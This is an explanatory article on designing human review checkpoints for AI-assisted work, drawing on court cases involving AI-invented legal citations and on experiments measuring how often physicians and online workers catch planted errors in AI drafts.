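# Human review checkpoints for AI-assisted work: where to place them, what to check and how to keep them from being skipped

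## What a review checkpoint is and how it can fail

A review checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person must examine an output before the work goes on. Editors, pharmacists and accountants used checkpoints long before generative AI. They have become more important because a language model can produce a wrong figure or an invented source in the same fluent prose as a correct one. Organisations that use AI for serious work often promise such a check. In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, the lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026) quote the usual wording, "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review", and point out that it doesn't specify who reviews, what that person sees, how much time they have, or whether they can reject the output without penalty.

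A customer emails an office furniture company to ask about forty desks, and a salesperson has an AI system draft a price quotation from the email, the price list and the customer's discount agreement. Before the salesperson sends the quotation, a mistake takes a minute to correct. Afterward, the customer can accept the price, build a budget on it or show it to a competitor. Sending is therefore the point of consequence, the moment after which an output affects someone outside the drafting process or is hard to undo. In other work, that moment is filing a document, paying a bill, deploying software or denying a claim.

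The company has to decide where to put its checkpoint (placement), what the reviewer must examine (scope), and what happens if nobody does the review (enforcement).

### Placement, scope and enforcement

A manager could approve the salesperson's request, the first draft or the finished quotation. Only a review of the finished quotation covers everything, since the AI system may change a price after an earlier approval. Loring and Baptista raise the same problem with AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own. A person who approves the goal at the start may never have approved the data the agent consulted or the messages it sent.

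But putting a checkpoint before every output would waste a lot of time. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim suggest looking for places where AI makes decisions with financial, legal or health-related outcomes. A person may need to check a customer-service chatbot that approves reimbursements, but one that tells people where to find a form probably needs only an occasional look. The quotation should have a checkpoint under that test.

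The review scope is a written list of what the reviewer must check, what source to check it against, and what counts as a failure. For the desks, it might tell the manager to compare the quantity with the customer's email, the unit price with the current price list, the discount with the signed agreement and the delivery date with the stock system, and to send the draft back if anything doesn't match. An instruction to "check the quotation" may lead the manager to judge only whether it sounds right, and language models are very good at writing text that sounds right even when it is wrong.

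COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a joint committee of five accounting and finance associations, gives a bookkeeping example of the same gap, in which an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents. In one version, management approves the posting from the AI's output alone. In the other, an employee redoes the match for all or some of the items before approving. In either case, the company could truthfully report that a person reviewed the entries. Reviewers left to choose their own method may tend towards the easy one. In a study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

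Checkpoints differ in how strictly they are enforced. An optional sign-off is an approval that policy or custom calls for, but the work can proceed without it. For example, a manager is supposed to check a quotation, but the salesperson can send it anyway. A hard gate is built into the system and blocks the work until someone records the review, for example by disabling the send button. COSO describes an AI assistant whose draft customer emails sometimes contained internal jargon and unannounced product plans. The remedy included a block on sharing drafts externally without human review. Either kind of checkpoint can have a review log, which records who reviewed what, when, for how long and with what result. If the system records only the click that opens the gate, the company cannot tell whether the review took five minutes or two seconds.

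### Before, during and after

People use "human oversight" for other arrangements too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the common vocabulary. A person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop monitors the work and intervenes on exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

Suppose the furniture company lets the AI system send quotations itself while a manager watches. If the manager sees a desk priced at two dollars, they can stop the run, but the first customer already has the offer. Watching is also difficult. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), when a system seldom needs help, its operators slide from taking part to passively taking in information and lose track of what is happening, yet they must stay alert enough to step in at the right moment.

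An audit comes later still. For example, someone checks fifty of last month's quotations, finds that the AI system used an expired price list, and replaces the list. This corrects future quotations, but customers already have last month's. Loring and Baptista object to calling all of this "human review", because advance approval can prevent an action, whereas later review can only detect it or limit the damage.

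Prevention is slow, however. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, review at each decision point is the most expensive and least scalable form of control, and legal AI may process thousands of pages in the time a lawyer takes to read one. Much of the business case for the AI system rests on its speed, which careful review takes away.

### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute it to people missing the cues that signal an error or believing the system's judgement is better than their own. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A manager who sees a plausible unit price already filled in has to doubt it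 before they have a reason to open the price list.

People who have to approve many mostly harmless items check them less carefully over time. This is called approval fatigue, and it can lead them to turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents working on users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking. They accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

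Attention also drops when there is rarely anything to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls on a screen. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and in a tenth for the other, and the second group missed it more often. The researchers repeatedly asked participants whether they had been focused on the task, and mind wandering accounted for much of the difference. Checking quotations is a different task, but a manager who has found nothing wrong in the last forty has much the same reason to lose focus.

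### How many faults get through

Two rates sum up how well a checkpoint works. The completion rate, *c*, is the share of outputs on which someone actually carries out the required review. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches when the review takes place. If the AI system produces *N* outputs and a share *p* of them are faulty, then

faults that get through = N × p × (1 − c × d)

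If a share *p* of *N* outputs is faulty, there are *N* × *p* faulty outputs. With 1,000 quotations and *p* = 2%, that is 20. The checkpoint stops a faulty output only if someone reviews it and notices the fault. If *c* is the share of faulty outputs that are reviewed and *d* is the share of those in which the reviewer notices the fault, the checkpoint stops a share *c* × *d* and the rest reach the customer. The rates below are illustrative.

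| Arrangement | c | d | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional review | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Mandatory review, same care | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Mandatory review, done in haste | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |

Making the review mandatory helps if managers review as carefully as before. If they rush and their detection rate falls below the break-even point of 0.3, the company was better off when they skipped four quotations in ten and read the others properly.

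Trained people have performed as badly as a detection rate of 0.2 implies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion attached to 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of cases rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Bad advice misled these radiologists, rather than haste, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to price quotations. Still, the radiologists looked at every case, so their completion rate was 100% despite the errors.

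The formula is crude. It counts a misspelt street name and a misplaced decimal point as one fault each, and it assumes that managers skip reviews at random. If they skip the quotations that look routine, and the faults are mostly in the odd-looking ones, optional review catches more faults than the table suggests.

A more serious simplification is treating *p* and *d* as independent, which they may not be. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the trials and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. If something similar holds for documents, reviewers will miss a larger share of faults as the AI system improves. If halving *p* to 1% lowers *d* from 0.5 to 0.3, mandatory review lets 7 faults through. That is fewer than the 10 that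 got through before the improvement, but more than the 5 that would get through if *d* had stayed at 0.5.

Reviewers often rush because they have too many items for the hours available. In seven hours, one reviewer can spend 504 seconds, a little over eight minutes, on each of 50 quotations. With 500 quotations, that falls to about 50 seconds each, which might be enough to open the customer's email and the price list side by side. Making review mandatory also reduces the time for each quotation. If the same staff go from reviewing 60% of quotations to reviewing all of them, the time for each falls by 40%, from 504 seconds to about 302. A company that installs a hard gate without adding reviewer hours should expect *c* to rise and *d* to fall.

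Instead of adding reviewer hours, an organization can reduce the number of items that need review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents, in which some rules block dangerous actions, others let low-risk actions through, and only the rest go to a person. The sorting depends on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. The furniture company might send quotations for repeat orders at list price without review and have its managers check only those with a discount. The sorting has to be accurate, because no reviewer will see a faulty quotation that has been classed as low-risk.

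### The control on paper and the control at work

None of these rates appears in a policy document. Loring and Baptista argue that people use the word "control" for three things: the control as stated, the mechanism that makes it operate, and the evidence that it operated. At the furniture company, the stated control is a sentence in the sales policy requiring a manager to review every AI-drafted quotation. The mechanism is the grey send button, the price list on the manager's screen, the eight minutes, and the manager's freedom to send a draft back without the sales director complaining. The evidence is the review log, including the drafts that managers rejected and why.

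Auditors have long tested a control's design separately from its operation. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for examining a company's financial controls, the auditor tests whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. The auditor then tests whether it does operate that way, and whether the people who perform it have that authority and competence. The standard also ranks ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective.

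A review log belongs with the documents, in the upper middle of that ranking. It shows the completion rate directly but can't show the detection rate, because a quotation with a fault the manager missed looks the same in the log as one with no fault. A long run of approvals also doesn't prove that the AI system's work deserved them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit AI agents to do, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

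To estimate *d*, the company can have a second person redo a sample of the reviews or use planted errors, which are known faults inserted to measure whether reviewers catch them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require this practice in airport baggage screening. Software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener who spots it that it was a test, and keeps a score. Screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

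Planting may even improve detection. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a rare letter and found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback on whether a target had been there. In later experiments, the benefit appeared only when the planted targets closely resembled the real ones. If document review works the same way, a company that plants only wrong discounts will make its managers better at spotting wrong discounts, but it will learn little about whether they would notice an impossible delivery date.

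## Court filings: a signature is required, but the check behind it is not defined

A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court signs it. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If the certification is false, the court can punish the lawyer, the firm and even the client. Illinois and Delaware have similar rules for their own courts.

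Rule 11 does not list what a reasonable inquiry includes, but judges have set a minimum. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied a 2024 appeals court holding that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite, which also confirms that the cases exist. This minimum does not specify who on a team does the reading, how far the signer can rely on a colleague, or what record to keep.

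An invented case starts to affect people outside the firm once it is filed. The other side has to look for it and answer it, and a judge may rely on it. A lawyer can delete the case before filing without anyone else hearing of it, but a later correction doesn't give back the time others have spent on it. Emergency motions carry an extra risk, because the judge may have to rule before the other side has responded.

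### How often courts find invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where generative AI invented material, typically citations. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Mondaq (2026) reported 1,870 cases on 11 August 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, reported 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day between the two 2026 counts.

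The database counts decisions, so it misses fake citations that nobody notices. It also covers many people who have no lawyer, so a law firm's review process can't help them. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a LawDistrict analysis in which people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the US cases.

In early 2024, about 2% of federal trial judges had issued 23 standing orders on AI (general instructions for every case in a judge's court), according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. By August 2026, Mondaq had counted 797 court orders on AI in filings. Most of these probably don't create a checkpoint. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a tracker that also includes rulings on individual lawyers, had 688 entries on AI in filings, but only 145 of its entries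 required disclosure or verification, and five prohibited AI.

### No human check: Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In June 2025, a lawyer who practised alone filed a brief asking Failla to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Others were real but did not contain the words he quoted.

He alone was responsible for checking the citations. He told the court that he had found cases through internet searches, run some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, run the brief through an AI cite-checker called Paxton, and then run it through AI again. He could have used the main commercial databases at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

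He said the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him, and added that even if this were true it would have made no difference, because he had still cited cases in his filings without reading them. He had also told another lawyer in the case that his tools couldn't verify citations to Westlaw, a commercial database. If such a tool doesn't flag a Westlaw citation, it may have been unable to look it up.

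Even a partial human check would very likely have exposed this brief. If someone had opened ten of the 60 citations at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the 14 fakes would have been

1 − C(46, 10) / C(60, 10) ≈ 95%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a single fake among the 60, however, the same sample would find it only one time in six. Spot checks can show that a brief is bad, but they are a poor way to establish that it is sound.

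A lawyer for another defendant noticed the fakes within two days and asked him to tell the court. He didn't, so the other lawyer did. When Failla demanded an explanation, the one he sent contained a false quotation, and a month later he submitted another brief with another nonexistent case. In February 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the client lost because of its lawyer's conduct and not on the merits. She rejected his excuse that he was short of time, saying that a lawyer who cannot verify a citation should leave it out.

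### A check that each lawyer left to another: Jordan v. CHA

Having more lawyers work on a filing does not necessarily keep made-up cases out of it. The Circuit Court of Cook County's order in *Jordan v. CHA* (2025) describes a motion that four partners at the firm Goldberg Segalla worked on. The firm filed it for the Chicago Housing Authority (CHA) in March 2025 to challenge a jury's award of $24 million to two children exposed to lead paint in a CHA-owned apartment. The motion cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case ChatGPT had made up, which appeared to support the CHA on the main dispute about evidence at the trial.

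The partner who drafted that passage did not check her citations. She knew that other partners would review the draft before filing and assumed that their review would cover her work. She sent it to a second partner. A third, an appellate specialist, led the team preparing the motion. The fourth, the lead trial lawyer, gave the draft a "final look-through" for typing errors and to check that it described the trial accurately. An assistant then filed the motion using a template that already contained his electronic signature. He told the judge that nobody, himself included, expected him to check more than 58 cases.

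Each person could point to someone else's review, but none of the lawyers at the hearing described anyone opening *Mack v. Anderson*. The lead lawyer's review covered typing errors and trial facts but not the cited authorities. He also believed that the firm prohibited AI, so he had no reason to suspect an AI error. However, five days before the filing, the firm had replaced its near-ban with a policy that allowed AI if the lawyer using it reviewed the output meticulously. An ordinary cite-check would have caught the case even if he didn't suspect AI.

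The lead lawyer argued that the Illinois rule gives no guidance on what a signer's reading has to involve. The judge did not hold that he had to read all 58 cases, but said a reasonable inquiry had to include at least reading a newly found, favourable case on the central dispute of the trial. The judge ordered him to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, and struck two sections of the motion. The drafting partner had lost her job but paid nothing in this case, because the rule applies only to the person who signs.

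The lawyers' conduct after the plaintiffs reported the fake case counted more heavily against them. In the 58 days before a hearing on it, the lead lawyer apparently didn't read the other cases, and at the hearing he said three times that only one citation was affected. The plaintiffs' lawyer then identified 14 places where the motion misdescribed real decisions. One was a claim that the state supreme court had approved a cut in damages, when the court had refused to make one. The firm blamed AI for only two fake cases across its filings and did not explain the other errors.

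### A second review that missed the errors: Sullivan & Cromwell

On 9 April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion asked the court to grant some relief *ex parte*, meaning before hearing from the other side. Nine days later, the partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026). Lawyers for the opposing side had found them.

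The firm required anyone who used AI to check every answer and citation independently. It also had a general process for reviewing citations, whether or not AI had produced them. Dietderich wrote that the AI policy had not been followed and that the citation review had missed both the AI errors and some that appeared to be manual. He did not say who had done either check or what the reviewers had compared.

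He was much more specific about training. Lawyers had to finish two modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked and verified that they had. The modules included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". He described no similar record of who had opened each citation in the filings, or whether anyone had done so before the motion went out. The firm may keep records he didn't mention, but with only those he described to the judge, it could not prove that anyone had verified the citations in this motion.

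Dietderich heard of the problem on a Thursday evening, and by Saturday the firm had re-reviewed every filing in the matter and listed corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Some corrections changed a page number, while others changed quoted words or the volume and year of a decision. The studies of rare targets suggest that a search is easier when reviewers know there is something to find, as these reviewers did.

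Opponents have a similar advantage because they read a brief looking for weaknesses. The firm that alerted Sullivan & Cromwell was Boies Schiller Flexner. Earlier in 2026, in a suit against Amazon, its own lawyers had missed AI errors introduced by a lawyer from another firm on their side, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Two incidents don't prove much, but they fit the idea that people read a colleague's draft with less suspicion than an adversary's.

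### A delegated check: Leiske v. Kidd

The most recent of the four cases concerns what a signer can delegate and when the firm has to answer for it. In January 2026, a senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery after using a generative AI tool to draft and condense arguments. He left the cite-check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. Five days later, the other side pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed cases.

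The partner blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check and filed a corrected brief the next day. It removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the wrong descriptions. For example, it cited one decision for a principle about company fiduciaries' personal financial stakes. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

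Will ordered the partner to explain the cite-check in detail, including what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases they had used, whether any lawyer had verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. These questions would also have been useful before filing.

The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) sets out her decision of 13 November. Lawyers may use paralegals and junior colleagues for cite-checking, but the signer is personally responsible for making a reasonable inquiry. Someone who knowingly puts AI-generated text into a brief must make sure that somebody has reviewed the authorities and that those authorities support the claims. Will fined the partner $2,500 and required him to pay it himself. She weighed his early attempts to shift the blame against his later acceptance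 of responsibility.

The firm paid nothing. Delaware's rule normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its partners' violations, so the firm had to show why it should be an exception. It had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and set up a working group in 2024. In July 2025 it adopted a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and by January 2026 more than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. The partner, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had been testing a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. Will concluded that the firm "did the right thing" and shouldn't be punished for one lawyer bypassing its controls.

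There is a good case for this result, because a firm would have less reason to adopt a policy if the penalty were the same without one. But bans, committees and training show how a firm designed its control, not whether its lawyers carry out the required review on an ordinary brief. Another firm could get the same protection by copying those measures without ever recording a cite-check. A court could encourage better evidence by also asking for the verification records of the firm's last ten AI-assisted filings.

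### A cite-check with a defined scope

These lawyers needed only a simple check. A usable citation review has three steps, which match the main types of error among the 3,609 documented errors that LawDistrict analyzed.

| Step | What the checker does | What counts as a failure | Share of documented errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the citation | Finds the decision in a court record or legal database and compares its name, court, date and number | No such decision exists, or the reference leads to another one | 53% |
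| Match the quotation | Finds the quoted words on the cited page | The words are missing or different | 20% |
| Match the proposition | Reads enough of the decision to see whether it supports the sentence in the brief | The decision concerns something else or went the other way | 26% |

*Mack v. Anderson* would have failed at the first step. Removing the quotation marks would have got the *Leiske* brief past the second step but not the third. A reviewer who checks only that each case exists would miss almost half of the documented errors. The true share could be higher, because judges and opponents can spot an invented case more easily than a distorted account of a real one.

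Suppose that the three steps take three minutes per citation. A brief with 60 citations then needs 180 minutes, or three hours, of checking, and a deadline doesn't change that. The number of checkers needed is

checkers = citations × 3 ÷ minutes available

With one hour left, the firm needs three people to check all 60 citations, or one person if it cuts the brief to 20. One person checking all 60 would have a minute for each and would probably skip the third step. Sometimes the lawyer can also get an extension. Reason's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reproduces a ruling against a Pennsylvania lawyer who said that he had rushed an AI-generated filing because he was running out of time. The judge replied that he could have asked for an extension, which she would readily have granted.

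Three minutes is an assumption. A well-known case cited for a familiar rule may take one minute, and a long decision on a disputed point may take twenty. Software can shorten the first step, leaving more time for reading, by looking up each reference in a database of real decisions. This is different from asking a language model whether the reference looks right. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free lookup tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit.

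Even so, checking citations takes far less time than dealing with the errors later. At three minutes each, checking the 58 cases in the Chicago motion would have taken just under three hours. The plaintiffs' lawyer spent 59.5 hours uncovering and documenting the errors, and the judge valued that time at $1,000 an hour to arrive at the $59,500 in sanctions.

The check has to cover the final text. If a partner adds two cases after the paralegal has finished, nobody has checked those two. The firm should freeze the citations three hours before it plans to file and send any later addition through the same steps. Late drafts also leave other signers little time to check them. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes another Delaware case, in which a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and the two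 other lawyers involved had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

A review log for this check needs one line per citation, with the checker's name, the time and the result of each step. Mondaq recommends something similar for filings likely to attract close scrutiny, partly because such a record can show good faith if an error gets through. With the log, the signer can see whether anyone skipped a citation, and can personally read the few cases the argument depends on. Courts may differ on whether that is enough. Failla's standard is that lawyers read what they cite, while Will accepted that others may do the cite-check as long as the signer makes sure it happened. The log helps with both, but the signer is still responsible when a paralegal does the check.

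### Certificates, links and sanctions

Courts can try to enforce such a check before, at or after filing, and many judges have chosen to require a certificate with the brief. Yeary (2026) collected examples of the wording. One federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania wants the parties to state that they have "checked the accuracy" of anything AI wrote, including citations. A New York state judge requires a certificate that a human has reviewed and verified the filing. Since 15 June 2026, Florida has required everyone who signs a filing in the state to certify that any AI-generated content in it is accurate.

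Critics object that a certificate duplicates Rule 11, because a lawyer's signature already certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who ignores that certification may well ignore a second one. Some judges now agree. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Fuentes withdrew an AI order after finding it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided against adopting a rule on AI. Some scholars also worried that the orders would discourage people from using AI, including people who can't afford a lawyer.

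A certificate can specify the check that "reasonable inquiry" leaves vague. The lead lawyer in Chicago read his draft and sincerely believed that checking the citations was somebody else's job. He would have found that harder to believe while signing a statement that a named person had opened all 58 cases. The signer also sees the certificate just before filing, while there is still time to act on it.

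This reply works only if the certificate is more specific than Rule 11, and "checked the accuracy" isn't much more so. The Pennsylvania lawyer who had rushed his filing was already subject to a standing order on AI, and the court had previously sanctioned him for citing made-up cases. When he cited another one, he argued that the order had not clearly called for "human verification only". The judge rejected the argument, but a list of required steps would have made it harder to make.

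Another weakness of certificates that apply only to AI-generated text is that the signer may not know the filing contains any. The Chicago lawyer believed that his firm banned AI, so he could have signed such a certificate in good faith. The same problem affects the certificate that federal judges in western North Carolina ask for, which, according to Law360, states that nobody used AI to prepare the brief. It would be better to certify that someone has opened every citation, whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

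A court could go further and require a link to each cited decision, or a copy of it. To supply the link, someone has to find the decision, which is the first step of the check. The judge and the other side can then open it in seconds. A link to a court's own records is safer than an attached copy, since an AI system can invent a decision's text as easily as its name. The requirement does little for the third step, because a lawyer can link to a real case without reading it. It also creates work for people without access to commercial databases, because some decisions are hard to find elsewhere. Affable's lawyer complained about this, although the case he got wrong was published and he had cited it correctly before.

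Sanctions come after the harm, so they can protect later cases only by changing behavior. However, LawDistrict found that similar errors led to anything from a warning to a suspension, and a lawyer who expects a warning has less reason to spend three hours checking. Some lawyers also keep filing faulty documents despite earlier sanctions or warnings. The Pennsylvania lawyer told the court that he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, and Affable's lawyer filed two more faulty documents after the first warning. The drafting partner in Chicago had been using AI for similar research in another case, where a different judge fined her ten dollars.

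Sanctions can, however, compensate lawyers who detect fake citations. In October 2026, Failla ordered Affable's lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the fake cases. According to National Law Review (2026), she reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report such citations. In all four cases, a lawyer for another party reported the problem. That arrangement fails when the other party has no lawyer, or when a judge has to decide an *ex parte* motion before anyone else has read it.

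Sanctions can also change a firm's procedures. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) describes a Kansas case in which the court fined a lawyer $5,000 and required him to file a certificate describing the specific checking procedures his firm would adopt. His partners had signed the brief without checking its accuracy. Unlike a fine, the certificate records who will check what, and the court can hold the firm to it if the problem recurs.

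The public figures show no sign so far that these measures have reduced errors. The database recorded 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, even as courts issued hundreds of orders. But it lists only the briefs that courts caught, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. Far more people may be using AI to write briefs, opponents have learned to look for fakes, and the count might have risen faster without the orders. The judge in *Jordan* was therefore a little too quick to treat the growing number of sanctions cases as evidence that earlier sanctions "have not stemmed the tide".

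Florida's rule would allow a better test. A researcher could open every citation in 100 briefs filed before 15 June 2026 and 100 filed after it, then compare the share that fail in each group. Briefs from a state without such a rule would serve as a control. Checking the Florida briefs would take 200 hours, assuming 20 citations per brief and three minutes per citation.

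## Checking AI drafts: messages to patients and figures from company reports

The court cases show checks that failed, but they can't show how often checks succeed, because nobody counts the invented citations that careful lawyers delete before filing. Experiments can measure that by planting errors, and two did so at the last step before an output went out. Physicians checked replies to patients in one, and members of the public checked emissions figures from company reports in the other.

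### Faulty replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctor through an online portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and the doctor edits and sends it. Sending is the step with consequences, since the patient may act on the advice straight away.

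Biro and colleagues simulated this checkpoint in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

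At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each fault, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of them. The checkpoint was in the right place and no draft could bypass it, but most of the faults would still have reached patients.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing anything. Since at least 65% missed each fault, at least 20% of all the physicians must have edited the draft but left the fault in. Anyone who treated every edit in a review log as a sign of careful reading would have given these physicians credit for a review that failed.

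In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. A hospital that asked its doctors whether the checkpoint worked would therefore have been reassured, which is a good reason to follow the auditors' rule that asking staff is never enough.

Twenty physicians is a small sample, so if 13 of them miss a fault, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The rate in a clinic could also be lower or higher than in the simulation. It could be lower because a doctor may know the patient and has more to lose from a bad reply. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the study were faulty, and if faults are rarer in practice, doctors may be less alert to them. Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their study the many sound drafts had lowered the physicians' vigilance.

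A bigger limitation is that every physician worked from AI drafts. Some might have overlooked the blood clot even if they had written the reply themselves, so we can't tell from the study how many of the misses the drafts caused.

The four faults also call for different kinds of checking. A physician can compare the medication name with the patient's medication list, and the vaccine advice with current guidance. The reply about the stomach bug leaves out an emergency, though it may contain no false statements, and the evidence for that emergency is in the patient's message. Review of these replies should therefore start with the patient's message. A physician who decides whether the symptoms need same-day care before opening the draft can then check the draft against that decision.

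### Wrong figures from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) reports a much larger experiment, the one with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. The participants were paid online workers in the United States. Each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, along with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from each table, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how.

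They varied three things at random, which produced eight groups:

- **Typing a correction.** Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. The others only had to click.
- **First impressions.** The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **A bonus.** Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy.

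The researchers then compared performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures than those who only clicked, and they accepted more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was still no worse, at 68% against 66%, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work had also discouraged them from flagging correct figures, which made up for the additional errors they missed.

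Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the work. Accuracy gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight. In a reply to a patient, a false alarm makes a doctor look again, while a missed blood clot can kill, so a clinic should accept quite a few false alarms to avoid one such miss. A company tidying up thousands of unimportant figures might reasonably prefer fewer interruptions.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Only one participant in ten won it, so it was worth an average of just 7.5 pence per person, and a larger reward might have worked. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying hard and were limited by the difficulty of the task. The first three figures had no clear influence either. That is mildly encouraging, but three good suggestions are far fewer than a doctor or a manager might see over months of good drafts.

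Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors, while the sceptics raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been better checkers for some other reason. Still, an organisation would be wise not to leave review entirely to people who championed the tool. In *Leiske*, for example, the partner who filed the unverified brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

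Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that were in the right place but broke one of the rules for what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A written review scope helps only if the reviewer knows enough to apply it, and these participants had no special training in emissions accounting.

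The time records were of limited use for judging the quality of a review. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, although slower participants did somewhat better in a model that adjusted for other differences. A logged time of two seconds is good evidence of a bad review, but 55 seconds is very little evidence either way.

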